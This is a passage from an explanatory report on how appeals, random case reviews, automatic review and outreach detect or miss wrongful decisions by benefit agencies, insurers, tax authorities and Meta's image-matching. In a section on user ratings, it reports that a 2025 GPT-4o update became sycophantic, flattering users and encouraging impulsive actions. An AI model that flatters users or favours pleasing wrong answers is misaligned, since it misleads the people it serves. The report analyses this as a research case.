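This approach is harder to use with a fully automated system, because a single program treats identical cases the same way. Human reviewers of appeals do differ, and an agency could measure how much the results depend on the reviewer by assigning appeals at random. But these differences arise only after someone has filed, so they provide no information about people who never appeal.

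### When experts agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The county could see whether a child was later placed outside the home only if a worker had decided to investigate, so the researchers tried to use expert judgment to fill in the missing outcomes.

They first trained a model to predict the workers' decisions. When the predicted chance of an investigation was below 5 per cent, they assumed that the workers were right and added the case to the training data as low risk. This made little difference on the real data from 2010 to 2014, because few predictions were that low, but it made a large difference in a simulation with many clear-cut cases. In the simulation, a model trained only on investigated cases made poor predictions about the others, and testing it only on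 investigated cases did not reveal the problem.

The method depends on consistent decisions being correct. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a bias or a mistaken belief. They suggest checking whether the consistent decisions affect demographic groups differently, but say this check isn't conclusive.

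The Dutch childcare benefit cases show that consistent decisions can be badly wrong. A model trained on decisions from the years when the tax authority and the highest court agreed would have learned their shared error with high confidence. Consistency is even weaker evidence of correctness when software makes the decisions, because a program with a faulty rule applies it every time.

### Encouraging appeals by lottery

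An agency can also create the variation it needs by encouraging randomly chosen people to appeal. Suppose it refuses 1,000 people and phones a random half of them to explain how to appeal.

| | Letter only | Letter and call |
|---|---|---|
| People refused | 500 | 500 |
| Appeals | 30 | 200 |
| Successful appeals | 20 | 110 |

The two halves should be alike apart from the call, so the call led to about 170 more appeals and 90 more successes. The lottery works as an instrument, as in the studies of legal representation:

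estimated share wrongly refused = difference in success / difference in appeals = (22% − 4%) / (40% − 6%) = 53%

If reviewers ruled correctly, about 53 per cent of the people who appealed only because of the call had been wrongly refused, compared with 67 per cent of those who appealed after receiving only the letter. The call also narrows the possible range for the share of all refused people who were wrongly refused, from between 4 and 98 per cent in the letter-only half to between 22 and 82 per cent in the other half.

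The 53 per cent applies to everyone only if the unrecorded facts that make someone respond to the call are unrelated to whether the agency wronged her, a further assumption that Chen and colleagues set out formally. It would fail if the call mainly persuaded people who already suspected a mistake. They think such assumptions are often implausible and prefer to train models on the range. In their loan simulation, this gave better predictions than using the single estimate, even when the data met the stronger assumption. They suggest this is because the ratio in the single estimate is hard to measure precisely.

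The call must also affect the result only by leading people to file. If the caller helps people find better evidence, some of the additional successes will come from people who would have filed without the call and lost.

Even a perfect lottery doesn't correct the reviewers' mistakes. In the Indianapolis property tax experiment described earlier, random offers of help led many more Black and Hispanic homeowners to appeal, but their successful appeals did not increase. Assessors may have turned down good appeals, but an analyst who took the rulings as true labels would conclude that the county had not overvalued the additional appellants' homes.

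### Faulty matches in Meta's image banks

Published accounts of deployed systems describe narrower uses of appeals than retraining a whole model. Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break the rules, and its software removes new posts that match them. Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to one of these banks, so the software removed many users' posts containing it. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98 per cent won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

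Meta had more than 200 correct labels for this image but kept making the same mistake. As in the Robodebt appeals, Meta corrected individual decisions but not the rule that produced them.

The Board recommended that frequent successful appeals should trigger a review of the banked image. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (updated in 2023) that most banks already had automated alerts for unusual rises in appeals. It expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends matching for a group of images after a small number of successful appeals, if the success rate is also high enough. Staff can then move a harmless image to a list that protects it from future removal. Meta declined to publish error rates for each policy's banks, saying they could cause confusion without more context.

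A circuit breaker can help people who never appealed, because removing one image from the bank stops every later match. Meta also restored other posts containing the Colombian cartoon. But the trigger depends on who appeals. Suppose the software wrongly removes each of two images 100 times, and suspends matching for review after 10 successful appeals. If the people who post the first image appeal and win at Group A's rates, they will win 32 appeals and trigger the review. If the people who post the second do so at Group B's rates, they will win 6, and the software will keep removing the second image.

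Meta's reply concerns matching against stored images. It does not describe retraining the AI models that judge new posts, so it isn't evidence that appeals have made those models less accurate for users who rarely complain. That claim is still an inference from how selective labels work.

### Learning why a reviewer disagreed

*Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a more elaborate system for sellers who appeal against restrictions on a large e-commerce platform. One employee decides each appeal first, and a second re-examines those the first rejected. Du and colleagues found that the second reviewer often reaches a different result by doing additional checks, such as contacting a supplier or verifying an invoice, rather than by reasoning better from the same documents. Li and Huang work at Amazon.

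A model trained only on the final decisions could not learn about these checks. The system therefore extracts from past cases the evidence, the reviewers' checks, what they concluded from each check, and the decision. For a new case, it finds similar past disagreements and identifies which checks are missing. It can recommend approval or rejection, or request specific information. It does this without changing the underlying language model.

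In tests before deployment, a language model alone agreed with the human experts in 70.8 per cent of cases. Adding the checks and the option to ask for information raised this to 87.5 per cent, and adding the past cases raised it to 95.8 per cent. After deployment, agreement was 96.3 per cent. Du and colleagues also report that every approval the system recommended was correct.

These results support recording why a reviewer changed a decision, since a missing invoice and a misread invoice call for different remedies. But the results measure agreement with the second reviewer, who may also be wrong. The finding about approvals shows that the system did not wrongly reinstate sellers, not whether it wrongly rejected any. The past cases also all come from sellers who appealed. If small sellers tend to give up when the platform restricts them, the system will contain few examples of the mistakes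 that affect them.

The design of the appeal form also limits what a system can learn. As TSPA's *User Appeals* points out, a form that accepts only a request for review is quick and simple but gives users no room to explain the context or identify the error. A free-text box can reveal much more about both the decision and the appeals process, but it complicates the process.

### Past decisions as examples for a language model

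A wrong decision that nobody appealed can also influence later decisions without retraining. An organisation may give a language model its written policy, a new request and a few similar past cases, and ask it to decide. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the recorded outcomes of such past cases affect a model's decision in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*.

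In one of their examples, a customer wanted a refund for a computer game bought nine days earlier, because an update had removed a feature the shop had advertised. She had played for three hours, over the two-hour limit for an automatic refund, so the policy left the decision to discretion. The researchers showed the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash three very similar past cases. When the recorded decisions were "deny", it approved the refund in none of six attempts. When they changed only those decisions to "approve", it approved the refund in all six.

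Across 65 such close calls, based on paraphrases of nine real policies, switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek and 33 points for another model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Suppose, in the example of the two groups, that the system retrieves three past cases at random from those in which the agency wrongly refused someone like the applicant. In Group A, 68 per cent of these cases are still recorded as refusals, so all three will be refusals about 31 per cent of the time (0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68). In Group B the share is 94 per cent, and all three will be refusals about 83 per cent of the time. A deserving applicant from Group B would therefore be much more likely to have only precedents that push the model towards refusing her.

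Yao and colleagues did not study appeals, and their results suggest that the effect would often be smaller. They chose requests that were difficult for the model and past cases that were nearly identical to those requests. When the past cases resembled a different request under the same policy, switching the recorded decisions changed DeepSeek's approval rate by only 9 points.

Past cases would still affect the model's decisions even if every recorded decision were corrected. When the researchers removed the decisions and left only the facts, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 points lower when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial. The request may have looked weaker beside strong cases. An agency that filled its database with successful appeals might therefore make the model more likely to deny people whose cases are good but less clear.

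Yao and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which a model decides each past case again from its facts before anyone uses that case as a precedent. This could catch a decision that contradicts its own file, but not one that was wrong because the person never sent a payslip.

### User ratings as a training signal

Chatbot developers also collect complaints in a much simpler form. Users can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can use the ratings to train the model to give answers that people like.

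On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' ratings, which can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the changes were made at once, the account does not show how much of the problem the ratings caused.

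A pleasing but wrong answer resembles a favourable error, because a user who doesn't notice the mistake has no reason to complain. Suppose 1,000 people receive a wrong answer that supports their plans, and 50 of them give it a thumbs-up while the 10 who notice the mistake give it a thumbs-down. Another 1,000 receive a correct but unwelcome answer, which gets 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. Ratings are 83 per cent positive for the wrong answer and 40 per cent positive for the correct one, so training on them would reward the mistake.

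Selection could make this worse if people who notice mistakes are less likely to rate answers, or if some groups of users rarely rate anything. OpenAI's explanation is about what the ratings reward, and does not show that raters differed from other users. Persuading more users to rate answers would solve only the selection problem. Even if all 2,000 people in the example had rated their answers, most of those who received the wrong one might still have approved of it because they did not know it was wrong.

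## Measuring errors by random review

To find errors that nobody contested, an institution can review a random sample of all its decisions, approvals as well as refusals. Qualified reviewers decide the sampled cases afresh without seeing the original result. If the reviewers are right, the share of cases they decide differently is an estimate of the error rate. People who never appeal have the same chance of selection as everyone else, and the reviewers can also find errors in people's favour.

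### How many cases to review

The number of cases needed depends on the expected error rate, p, and the acceptable margin of error, m. At 95 per cent confidence it is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

For an error rate of 10 per cent and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03², or about 385 cases. If the institution repeated the review many times with new samples, about 95 per cent of its estimates would fall within 3 points of the true rate. That number is about the same whether the institution makes 50,000 decisions a year or 5 million, but it needs that many cases for each group it wants to measure. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

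A random sample may include too few cases from a small group to measure its error rate, unless the institution deliberately samples more of them. Suppose the benefits agency in the earlier example makes 90,000 decisions a year about Group A and 10,000 about Group B, with error rates of 10 and 20 per cent respectively, as in that example. It can review 800 cases.

| | Sample in proportion to decisions | Equal samples |
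|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed, Group A | 720 | 400 |
| Cases reviewed, Group B | 80 | 400 |
| Error rate, Group A | 10% ± 2.2 points | 10% ± 2.9 points |
| Error rate, Group B | 20% ± 8.8 points | 20% ± 3.9 points |
| Error rate, all decisions | 11% ± 2.2 points | 11% ± 2.7 points |

Equal samples give a much better estimate for Group B and slightly worse ones for Group A and for the agency as a whole. Reviewers would find about 40 errors in Group A's sample and 80 in Group B's, or 15 per cent of the 800 cases. That figure overstates the overall rate because Group B makes up half the sample but only a tenth of the decisions, so the agency has to reweight the results. Each sampled case represents 225 decisions in Group A and 25 in Group B, so the estimated total is 40 × 225 + 80 × 25 = 11,000 errors, or 11 per cent of all decisions.

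Reweighting is reliable here, unlike with appeals, because the agency set each person's chance of selection and so knows it exactly. Appeal rates can still help the agency decide whom to oversample, such as people in districts where few people appeal or people who never answered a notice.

### Food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps poor households in the United States buy food. Every month, states review a sample of household files, about 50,000 a year in total, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) rechecks about half, according to FOX 5 NY's *USDA*. When states find errors, they must pay households any benefits they were owed and recover any overpayments.

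USDA (2026) puts the payment error rate at 10.62 per cent, or $10.1 billion, for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The rate is a share of dollars, not households, and it adds overpayments and underpayments together. Maryland's 2024 rate of 13.64 per cent consisted of 8.85 per cent in overpayments and 4.79 per cent in underpayments, according to leppekja's *Do states accurately determine eligibility and benefits?*.

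The rate leaves out errors below a threshold, which was $57 in 2025, and households that a state wrongly refused. A $60 overpayment therefore counts toward the rate, but refusing a family that should have received $500 does not.

States measure refusals separately, through a "case and procedural error rate". The national rate was about 36 per cent between October 2025 and February 2026, and Georgia's was 83 per cent, according to the *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2026) from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS). These are the states' own unweighted figures. They also include procedural faults, such as a defective notice, so the national rate doesn't mean that 36 per cent of refused households were eligible.

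### Unemployment insurance

The US unemployment insurance programme checks refusals more thoroughly. Under Benefit Accuracy Measurement, each state draws random samples every week. Over a year, these must include at least 480 paid claims (360 in the ten smallest states) and 150 denials of each of three types, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025). Investigators check the agency's records and try to contact the claimant, employers and anyone else with relevant information. They know which claims the state denied and why, so the review isn't blind.

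For paid claims, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* gives an overpayment rate of 12.65 per cent and an underpayment rate of 0.50 per cent for the 2025 reporting year. The denial results below come from the department's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B* and cover July 2022 to June 2023. The department has since published denial tables for 2024.

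| Reason for denial | Denials | Wrongly denied | Wrongly denied and not yet corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient past earnings or work | 1.43 million | 11.3% ± 0.8 points | 9.6% |
| How the job ended | 1.41 million | 11.1% ± 0.7 points | 9.4% |
| Other grounds, such as not being available for work | 3.30 million | 12.9% ± 0.7 points | 10.8% |

The last column excludes denials that the agency corrected or the claimant overturned on appeal before the investigator finished. Applying the rates to the number of denials gives about 743,000 wrongful denials, of which only about 119,000, or 16 per cent, had been corrected by then. States are meant to finish most of these investigations within 90 days, so some claimants may have won later. Even so, few records show so directly how many errors appeals had not yet corrected.

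Reviewers of a denial check only the issue on which the state based it. A worker wrongly judged unavailable for work might still have been ineligible because of how her last job ended, so some of the 743,000 denials may not have cost anyone money. The department doesn't estimate the sum lost. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke 2025), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, cites a 1998 pilot study which estimated that wrongful denials might cost workers over 3 per cent of all regular state benefits paid. If that share still held, the loss would be about $1.1 billion a year, six times the underpayments in the 2025 figures.

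With 150 cases of each type, a state can estimate a 10 per cent error rate only to within about 5 percentage points. It can learn little about smaller groups. If a fifth of the sampled claimants needed an interpreter, the margin of error for those 30 people would be about 11 points.

The samples can still help a state find the cause of its errors. O'Rourke compares denials for insufficient earnings in Georgia, where 35 per cent were wrongful, with those in California, where 26 per cent were. Incorrect wage records accounted for 98 per cent of Georgia's errors, so the state needs better wage data. California made some kind of error in 97 per cent of these denials, but nearly three-quarters of its errors were failures to follow the procedure for considering other periods of work, in cases where the claimant was ineligible anyway. California could fix most of these procedural errors without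 changing many results.

### Fifteen years of quality review for veterans

Reviewing randomly selected cases does not guarantee better decisions. The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over benefits for US veterans. For nearly 15 years, it randomly selected between 5 and 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of full-time lawyers. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

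Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, compared decisions that lawyers had reviewed with unreviewed ones, among almost 600,000 cases. The comparison was fair because the reviewed cases were selected at random. If the lawyers had caught the errors that mattered, veterans should have appealed a smaller share of the reviewed decisions to the courts, and the courts should have reversed a smaller share. They found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

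They attribute this to the programme's two aims, correcting errors and producing an accuracy rate for the Board. A reviewer who objects to more drafts may prevent more mistakes but makes the Board look less accurate. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress and other overseers. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* notes that the Board reported 94 per cent accuracy for 2018, when it decided 62 per cent more cases than in 2017. David Ames, who once ran the review office and co-wrote both studies, called the rate "an essentially arbitrary number", according to Medical Xpress (2019).

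The study shows that an accuracy rate needs an outside check, particularly when the institution that calculates it will be judged by it. It doesn't show that an independent review would fail, because the Board's lawyers looked for legal errors in a draft that a judge had already written and did not decide the case afresh. The Board now also monitors what happens when veterans take its decisions to court, but the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Board had not fully assessed the causes of its common errors.

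### What reviewers can miss

Reviewers who share the institution's mistaken view of the law will confirm its errors, as the Dutch court did in the childcare benefit cases. Sampling more cases would make the estimated error rate more precise but would not remove this bias. An institution could guard against it by using some outside reviewers and asking lawyers who represent claimants to check the reviewers' instructions.

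How thoroughly reviewers investigate also affects how much error they find. In a 1991 pilot, the Labor Department compared telephone and in-person investigations of paid unemployment claims. Telephone investigations cost about half as much, but in three of the four states they found only 60 per cent as much overpayment. In the 2023 reporting year, fewer than 1 per cent of the investigations of paid claims included an in-person interview.

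People who never answered the original notice may not answer the reviewer either, though this is less of a problem in random tax audits than in mail audits. In the unemployment reviews, investigators completed about 97 per cent of the denial cases, but they did so without interviewing the claimant in 57 per cent of denials over past earnings or work, 49 per cent of denials over how the job ended, and 43 per cent of other denials.

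The Labor Department says investigators can usually get enough information from records and employers. That seems reasonable for a dispute over wages, but an employer might report that a worker resigned when she would have said that he had stopped giving her shifts. If the investigator can't reach her, the file supports the denial, so the measured rate of wrongful denials could be too low. Among paid claims, investigators found errors in 25 per cent of cases in which the claimant did not respond and 14 per cent of those in which the claimant did. Part of that gap may exist because failing to answer can itself affect eligibility, but it is still risky to assume that the two groups are alike.

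Incomplete files can also make an error rate too high. In Medicaid, insufficient documentation accounted for 77.2 per cent of improper payments in 2025, according to KFF's *A Look at the Medicaid Payment Error Rate Measurement (PERM) Program*. Improper payments were 6.1 per cent of spending, so about 4.7 points of that came from insufficient documentation. Some of the patients whose documents were missing may have been eligible.

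### Penalties for measured errors

Under a law signed in July 2025, most states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6 per cent or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of their residents' benefits, starting as early as October 2027. A state that distributes $1 billion a year would owe at least $50 million at a rate of 6 per cent and nothing at a rate just below that. This gives states good reason to improve their computer systems and staff training, but also a reason to refuse doubtful claims.

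Suppose 100 applicants have irregular earnings and 70 of them are eligible. If the state approves everyone, it makes 30 wrongful awards, which raise its payment error rate. If it refuses everyone, it makes 70 wrongful refusals, which don't affect that rate. Refusing everyone therefore gives the state a lower payment error rate, even though it makes more than twice as many errors. An agency that watches only its appeals drifts the other way, towards leniency.

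It is too early to say whether states are doing this. NCDHHS's *State-Reported Summary Data, Active Cases* (2026) gives a preliminary national payment error rate of 9.58 per cent for fiscal 2026, down from 10.62 per cent. The error rate for refusals also appears to have fallen, from about 38 to 36 per cent, which doesn't suggest a general rise in wrongful refusals. In Illinois, however, the payment error rate fell from 14.7 to 11.3 per cent while the error rate for refusals rose from 42 to 49 per cent. In Alaska, both rates fell. APHSA (2026), an association of state agencies, warns that payment error rates can fluctuate significantly. Neither rate measures how many eligible people a state turned away.

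The penalties create another odd incentive for states with very high error rates. Alaska had the highest rate in the country, at 23 per cent, so it may not have to share the cost of benefits until as late as 2030, according to WTOP News' *Alaska’s persistently high SNAP payment errors top nation for fourth consecutive year* (2026). Counting wrongful refusals in the rate that determines the penalty would remove the advantage of refusing doubtful claims. Reviewers would have to estimate what each refused household should have received, as they already do for underpayments.

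### What appeals add to a random sample

A worker whose employer stopped giving her shifts may have text messages that prove it. The agency's file doesn't contain them, so a reviewer won't know to ask for them. If she appeals and wins, the agency learns to question that employer's reports and can tell its reviewers to look for similar cases. The random sample then helps the agency estimate how common the error is.

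Appeals are also better than random review at revealing rare faults. If a programming error affects 1 decision in 10,000, a random sample of 385 cases has about a 96 per cent chance of missing it. Among a million decisions, the error would harm 100 people. Even if only five of them appealed, an alert official could notice that their cases had something in common.

An agency can also check which errors in its sample people successfully appealed. In the samples of 400, it would find successful appeals for about 13 of the 40 errors in Group A and 5 of the 80 in Group B. It could then estimate the chance that an appeal corrects an error in each group, which it could not do from appeal records alone. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, but enough to show that appeals correct a much smaller share of the errors in Group B.

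## Automatic review, outreach and help with appeals

An institution can use a random sample to estimate how many people it has wronged, but it corrects only the cases in the sample. To help the rest, it can review decisions without waiting for a request, write to people who may have been wronged, or make it easier to appeal. Automatic review requires nothing from the affected person, outreach requires a reply, and help with appeals still requires the person to pursue one.

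### Automatic review in Medicare Advantage

A Medicare Advantage patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment must first appeal to the insurer. If the insurer upholds any part of the refusal, it has to send the case to an independent reviewer, according to CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*. Unlike a UK disability claimant who loses a reconsideration, the patient doesn't have to file again. The reviewer has 72 hours to decide an urgent request and normally 30 days to decide other requests for treatment.

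This rule doesn't cover every case. If the insurer dismisses an appeal without deciding it, perhaps because it thinks a relative had no authority to file, the patient has 65 days to ask the reviewer in writing to look at the dismissal. She also has to make a request if she loses before the reviewer and wants to go to a judge.

The reviewer received 165,000 appeals in 2022 and overturned 3.0 per cent of the denials, or about 5,000, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals for Denied Services or Treatments*. It had overturned 7.1 per cent in 2016, but appeals rose from 3.1 to 5.6 per 1,000 members over the same period, so successful appeals per 1,000 members fell less sharply, from about 0.22 to 0.17. The share overturned in 2022 ranged from 1.7 per cent for medical equipment to 6.3 per cent for emergency room visits.

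These reviews correct few errors directly. Of every 1,000 prior authorization denials in 2024, 885 were not appealed, so nobody reviewed them. Most of the appeals succeeded, which left only about 22 denials for the reviewer. If the reviewer overturned 9 per cent of those, the share in 2019 according to the US health department's inspector general, it would correct only two. Automatic review can therefore make a large difference only if it changes how insurers behave before a case reaches the reviewer.

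### Whether automatic review makes insurers more careful

HHS OIG's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023) suggests that insurers may check their decisions more carefully when they know an outside reviewer will look at them, which it calls a "sentinel effect". In 2019, Medicare Advantage insurers, which are subject to automatic outside review, overturned 82 per cent of the denials that people appealed, compared with 36 per cent for Medicaid managed care plans, which are not.

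The two programmes differ in many other ways, so it helps to compare the same insurer in both. In KFF's 2025 figures, Centene overturned more than 90 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage but no more than 48 per cent in Medicaid, which fits the inspector general's suggestion. But UnitedHealth overturned 81 per cent in Medicaid without automatic review.

Overturn rates also vary widely within Medicare Advantage, even though the same forwarding rule applies to every service. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that insurers overturned 95 per cent of appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities, 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation and 36 per cent for long-term care hospitals. Differences in the type of care in dispute could therefore account for some of the gap between the two programmes.

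KFF also suggests that insurers may reverse refusals to protect their star ratings, Medicare's public measure of quality. The independent reviewer's decisions count towards these ratings, and losing a case lowers them. If few people appeal, an insurer may prefer to refuse many requests and give in to anyone who objects. It could then keep a faulty practice at little cost, as the Australian department that ran Robodebt did. Automatic review would give insurers more reason to concede without improving their first decisions.

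The nursing facility figures are consistent with this. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12 per cent of requests for admission, and people appealed 18 per cent of the refusals, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. Of every 1,000 refusals, insurers reversed about 171 on appeal and sent about 9 to the reviewer. Nobody appealed the other 820. If the prospect of review had made insurers more careful from the start, we would expect fewer of their refusals to be reversed on appeal. But the figures don't show why insurers reversed them, and some reversals may have come after missing documents arrived.

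### Automatic review compared with review on request

Few Medicaid denials get an outside review, which people have to request. In 2019, 14 of the 37 states that HHS OIG surveyed offered one after a plan had upheld its own denial. Only 5 per cent of those denials reached an outside reviewer, who overturned 46 per cent of them, or about 23 of every 1,000 denials that plans had upheld.

If all 1,000 had gone to the reviewer automatically, the overturn rate would probably have been lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review. But even at the 9 per cent rate in Medicare Advantage, the reviewer would have overturned 90, almost four times as many. This is a good reason to make a second review automatic, even if it doesn't change how carefully insurers decide.

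Someone still has to file the first appeal. Regulators could remove that step too by sending every denial to the reviewer, but Medicare Advantage insurers issued 4.1 million prior authorization denials in 2024, about 25 times the reviewer's caseload in 2022. To limit the caseload, regulators could forward only certain kinds of denial, such as denials of nursing facility care. They could choose which kinds by reviewing random samples of denials, since a high overturn rate among the few that are appealed may not hold for the rest.

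### Rechecking past cases after a known error

An institution that discovers a fault can search for everyone affected. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) did this after finding that it had underpaid State Pensions to some people who were married, widowed or over 80. DWP's *Baroness Sherlock letter* describes how the department scanned its files for likely cases, reviewed them, and told people about any change to their pension and the arrears they would receive.

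DWP's *State Pension underpayments* (2025) reports that the department found 130,948 underpayments, worth £804.7 million, between January 2021 and March 2025. It had underpaid 37 per cent of the over-80s whose cases it reviewed, 15 per cent of the married people and 11 per cent of the widowed. Widowed people received the largest arrears, £11,725 on average. Most of the people underpaid did not have to notice the error or ask for a correction, although some had up to two years to supply more information. Some had died, and the department could not always find an estate to pay.

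A second exercise, for parents and carers whose National Insurance records lacked Home Responsibilities Protection, was much less successful. A blank entry could mean that the government had made a mistake or that the person had never qualified, and the record alone could not show which. The tax authority, HMRC, wrote to people over pension age who had no such entry and invited them to apply.

| | Search of DWP's own records | Letters inviting applications |
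|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2021 to March 2025 | January 2024 to March 2025 |
| Scale | About 877,500 reviews | 370,018 letters |
| Underpayments found | 130,948 | 12,379 |
| Arrears | £804.7 million | About £104 million |

The figures for the letters come from DWP's *Home Responsibilities Protection (HRP) State Pension underpayments* (2025). HMRC processed 44,296 applications from people over pension age, or about 12 for every 100 letters. The response rate to the letters was probably lower, because some people applied after seeing the issue in the news.

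The department had estimated that around 194,000 people could receive corrections worth £1.1 billion, according to Financial Reporter's *Government failing to reach ‘vast majority’ of mothers*. By March 2025 it had found about 6 per cent of them and paid 9 per cent of the money. An earlier official estimate, cited by the consultancy LCP, put the number of underpaid pensioners at 187,000, including 43,000 who had died and so could not have replied. That still leaves well over 100,000 living people whom the exercise had not reached.

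The department later cut the amount it expected to pay. According to LCP, whose partner Steve Webb is a former pensions minister and a critic of the exercise, it did so because it expected to find a smaller share of the people entitled to money, not because it thought the problem was smaller. The poor response to the letters would therefore make the error look less serious to anyone who judged its scale by the sum set aside to correct it.

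### Why people ignore a letter that offers them money

Many women who received the HMRC letter did not read it in full because they took it for a scam or assumed it did not concern them. Others read it but struggled to see why it was relevant. Fraudsters might also send unexpected, official-looking letters about money owed, so a larger promised sum might make people more suspicious.

*Exploring take up of missing Home Responsibilities Protection* lists several ways HMRC tried to reassure people: a web page where they could check that the letter was genuine, work with charities such as Age UK and Citizens Advice, and television appearances featuring people who had received thousands of pounds. But many of the women rarely went online, so a web page was of limited use to them. An adviser they already trusted, or a telephone number printed on their usual pension letter, might have worked better,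 though this would need testing.

The UK exercise had no comparison group, so it can't show how many more people applied because of the letters. The property tax experiment in Indianapolis was better designed for that purpose. Holz and colleagues built on earlier research into property tax appeals, including work by Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner on protests in Texas. They assume that a homeowner appeals if

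chance of success × tax saving if successful > cost of appealing

Both sides of this inequality are the homeowner's own estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose she thinks she has a 20 per cent chance of saving $300 and that filing would take $80 worth of her time. The appeal is worth $60 to her, so she doesn't file. Learning that other owners save more might change her mind, if she thinks their experience applies to her. A step-by-step guide could reduce the time she expects filing to take. A guarantee that she will receive at least $75 if she appeals would raise the value of appealing to $120, even if she still expects to lose.

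The offers of information, guides and insurance greatly increased filing but did not produce equal results. In the group without help, about 8 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women appealed, judging by the gap Holz and colleagues report. Learning the average saving raised women's filing rate by 233 per cent, to about 16 per cent, while men did not respond. Yet across all the offers, only men became significantly more likely to win a reduction. The results by race, described earlier, followed a similar pattern.

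The researchers found no evidence that women had chosen worse comparable homes to support their appeals. In the separate experiment with county assessors, women were 10 per cent less likely than men to get a reply to a request for help, and mentioning evidence closed about 70 per cent of that gap. Holz and colleagues conclude that appeals are not a remedy for biased assessments. The outreach experiment involved so few appeals that it could have missed a modest rise in women's successes, so its result is a reason for caution about outreach but does not prove that outreach fails. It does show that an agency should measure how many people get a correction, as well as how many file an appeal.

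### Clinics, navigators and agents

Some people need help with the appeal itself. A navigator can explain a notice and list the documents to send, usually without acting as the person's representative. In the United States, low-income taxpayer clinics also represent people in disputes with the IRS, for free or a small fee. A clinic could tell a mother which school record proves that her child lives with her, and challenge an examiner who wrongly rejects it. The conceded Tax Court cases described earlier suggest that some eligible people need this kind of help.

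But she has to open the audit letter, realise that she can dispute the result, and find the clinic before the deadline. Most of the roughly 40 per cent of taxpayers who never answer an EITC mail audit drop out before that point. A clinic's success rate, like a lawyer's, doesn't measure how much it helps, because its clients may have had stronger cases to begin with.

Commercial agents seek out clients, but only where the expected fee exceeds the cost of the case. Suppose an agent charges 30 per cent of the first year's saving and spends $150 on each case. Correcting a 10 per cent overvaluation of a $1 million home in Chicago would earn the agent about $507, while the same correction to a $150,000 home would earn $76. The agent would take only the first case, even though the county overvalued both homes by the same percentage. If software cut the agent's cost to $50 per case, both would be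 profitable.

This reasoning only partly fits Cook County. In Liu's data, appellants in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods hired agents less often, while the home's value made no clear difference to whether they hired one. Cheaper services might not close the gap if agents don't advertise in those neighbourhoods or owners there don't trust them.

### Appeals drafted with AI

A language model can explain a refusal in plain words, suggest what evidence to gather and draft an appeal in minutes. This could help at several stages where people drop out, especially people who struggle to write or don't speak the official language well. It can't replace a lost payslip or help someone who never opened the notice. It may also add false facts or irrelevant law, which could damage a good case.

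If a company selling such a tool reported that 80 per cent of its customers won their appeals, the figure would show very little about whether the tool helped. According to KFF, insurers overturned 80.7 per cent of all appealed Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, so the customers might have done just as well without the tool. A fair test would offer the tool to a random half of the people an insurer refuses, then compare how many people in each half get their treatment, whether or not they use the tool.

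Cheaper drafting could also make appeals less informative. In the earlier example based on Shavell's argument, an appeal was worth $1,600 to someone wrongly refused and $400 to someone rightly refused. Appealing cost $500 in Group A and $1,800 in Group B, so only wronged people in Group A filed. Suppose an AI tool reduces the cost by $300 for anyone who uses it. In Group B, the cost falls to $1,500, so wronged people begin to appeal. In Group A, it falls to $200, so rightly refused people begin to appeal too.

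If both groups use the tool, appeals uncover more errors but also include many weak cases. If only Group A uses it, all the additional appeals are weak, because the wronged people in Group A were already appealing. The agency's workload grows, its overturn rate falls, and nobody in Group B is better off.

### How help can widen the gap

Help with appeals can also correct more errors and still increase inequality. Suppose 40 per cent of wronged people in Group A appeal and 10 per cent in Group B, as in the example of the benefits agency. A new service then persuades half of the remaining wronged people in Group A to appeal, but only a tenth of those in Group B, because fewer of them have heard of it. The rates rise to 70 and 19 per cent, and the gap grows from 30 to 51 percentage points. If the service later persuades half of the wronged people in Group B who still have not appealed, their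 rate reaches 59.5 per cent and the gap shrinks to 10.5 points.

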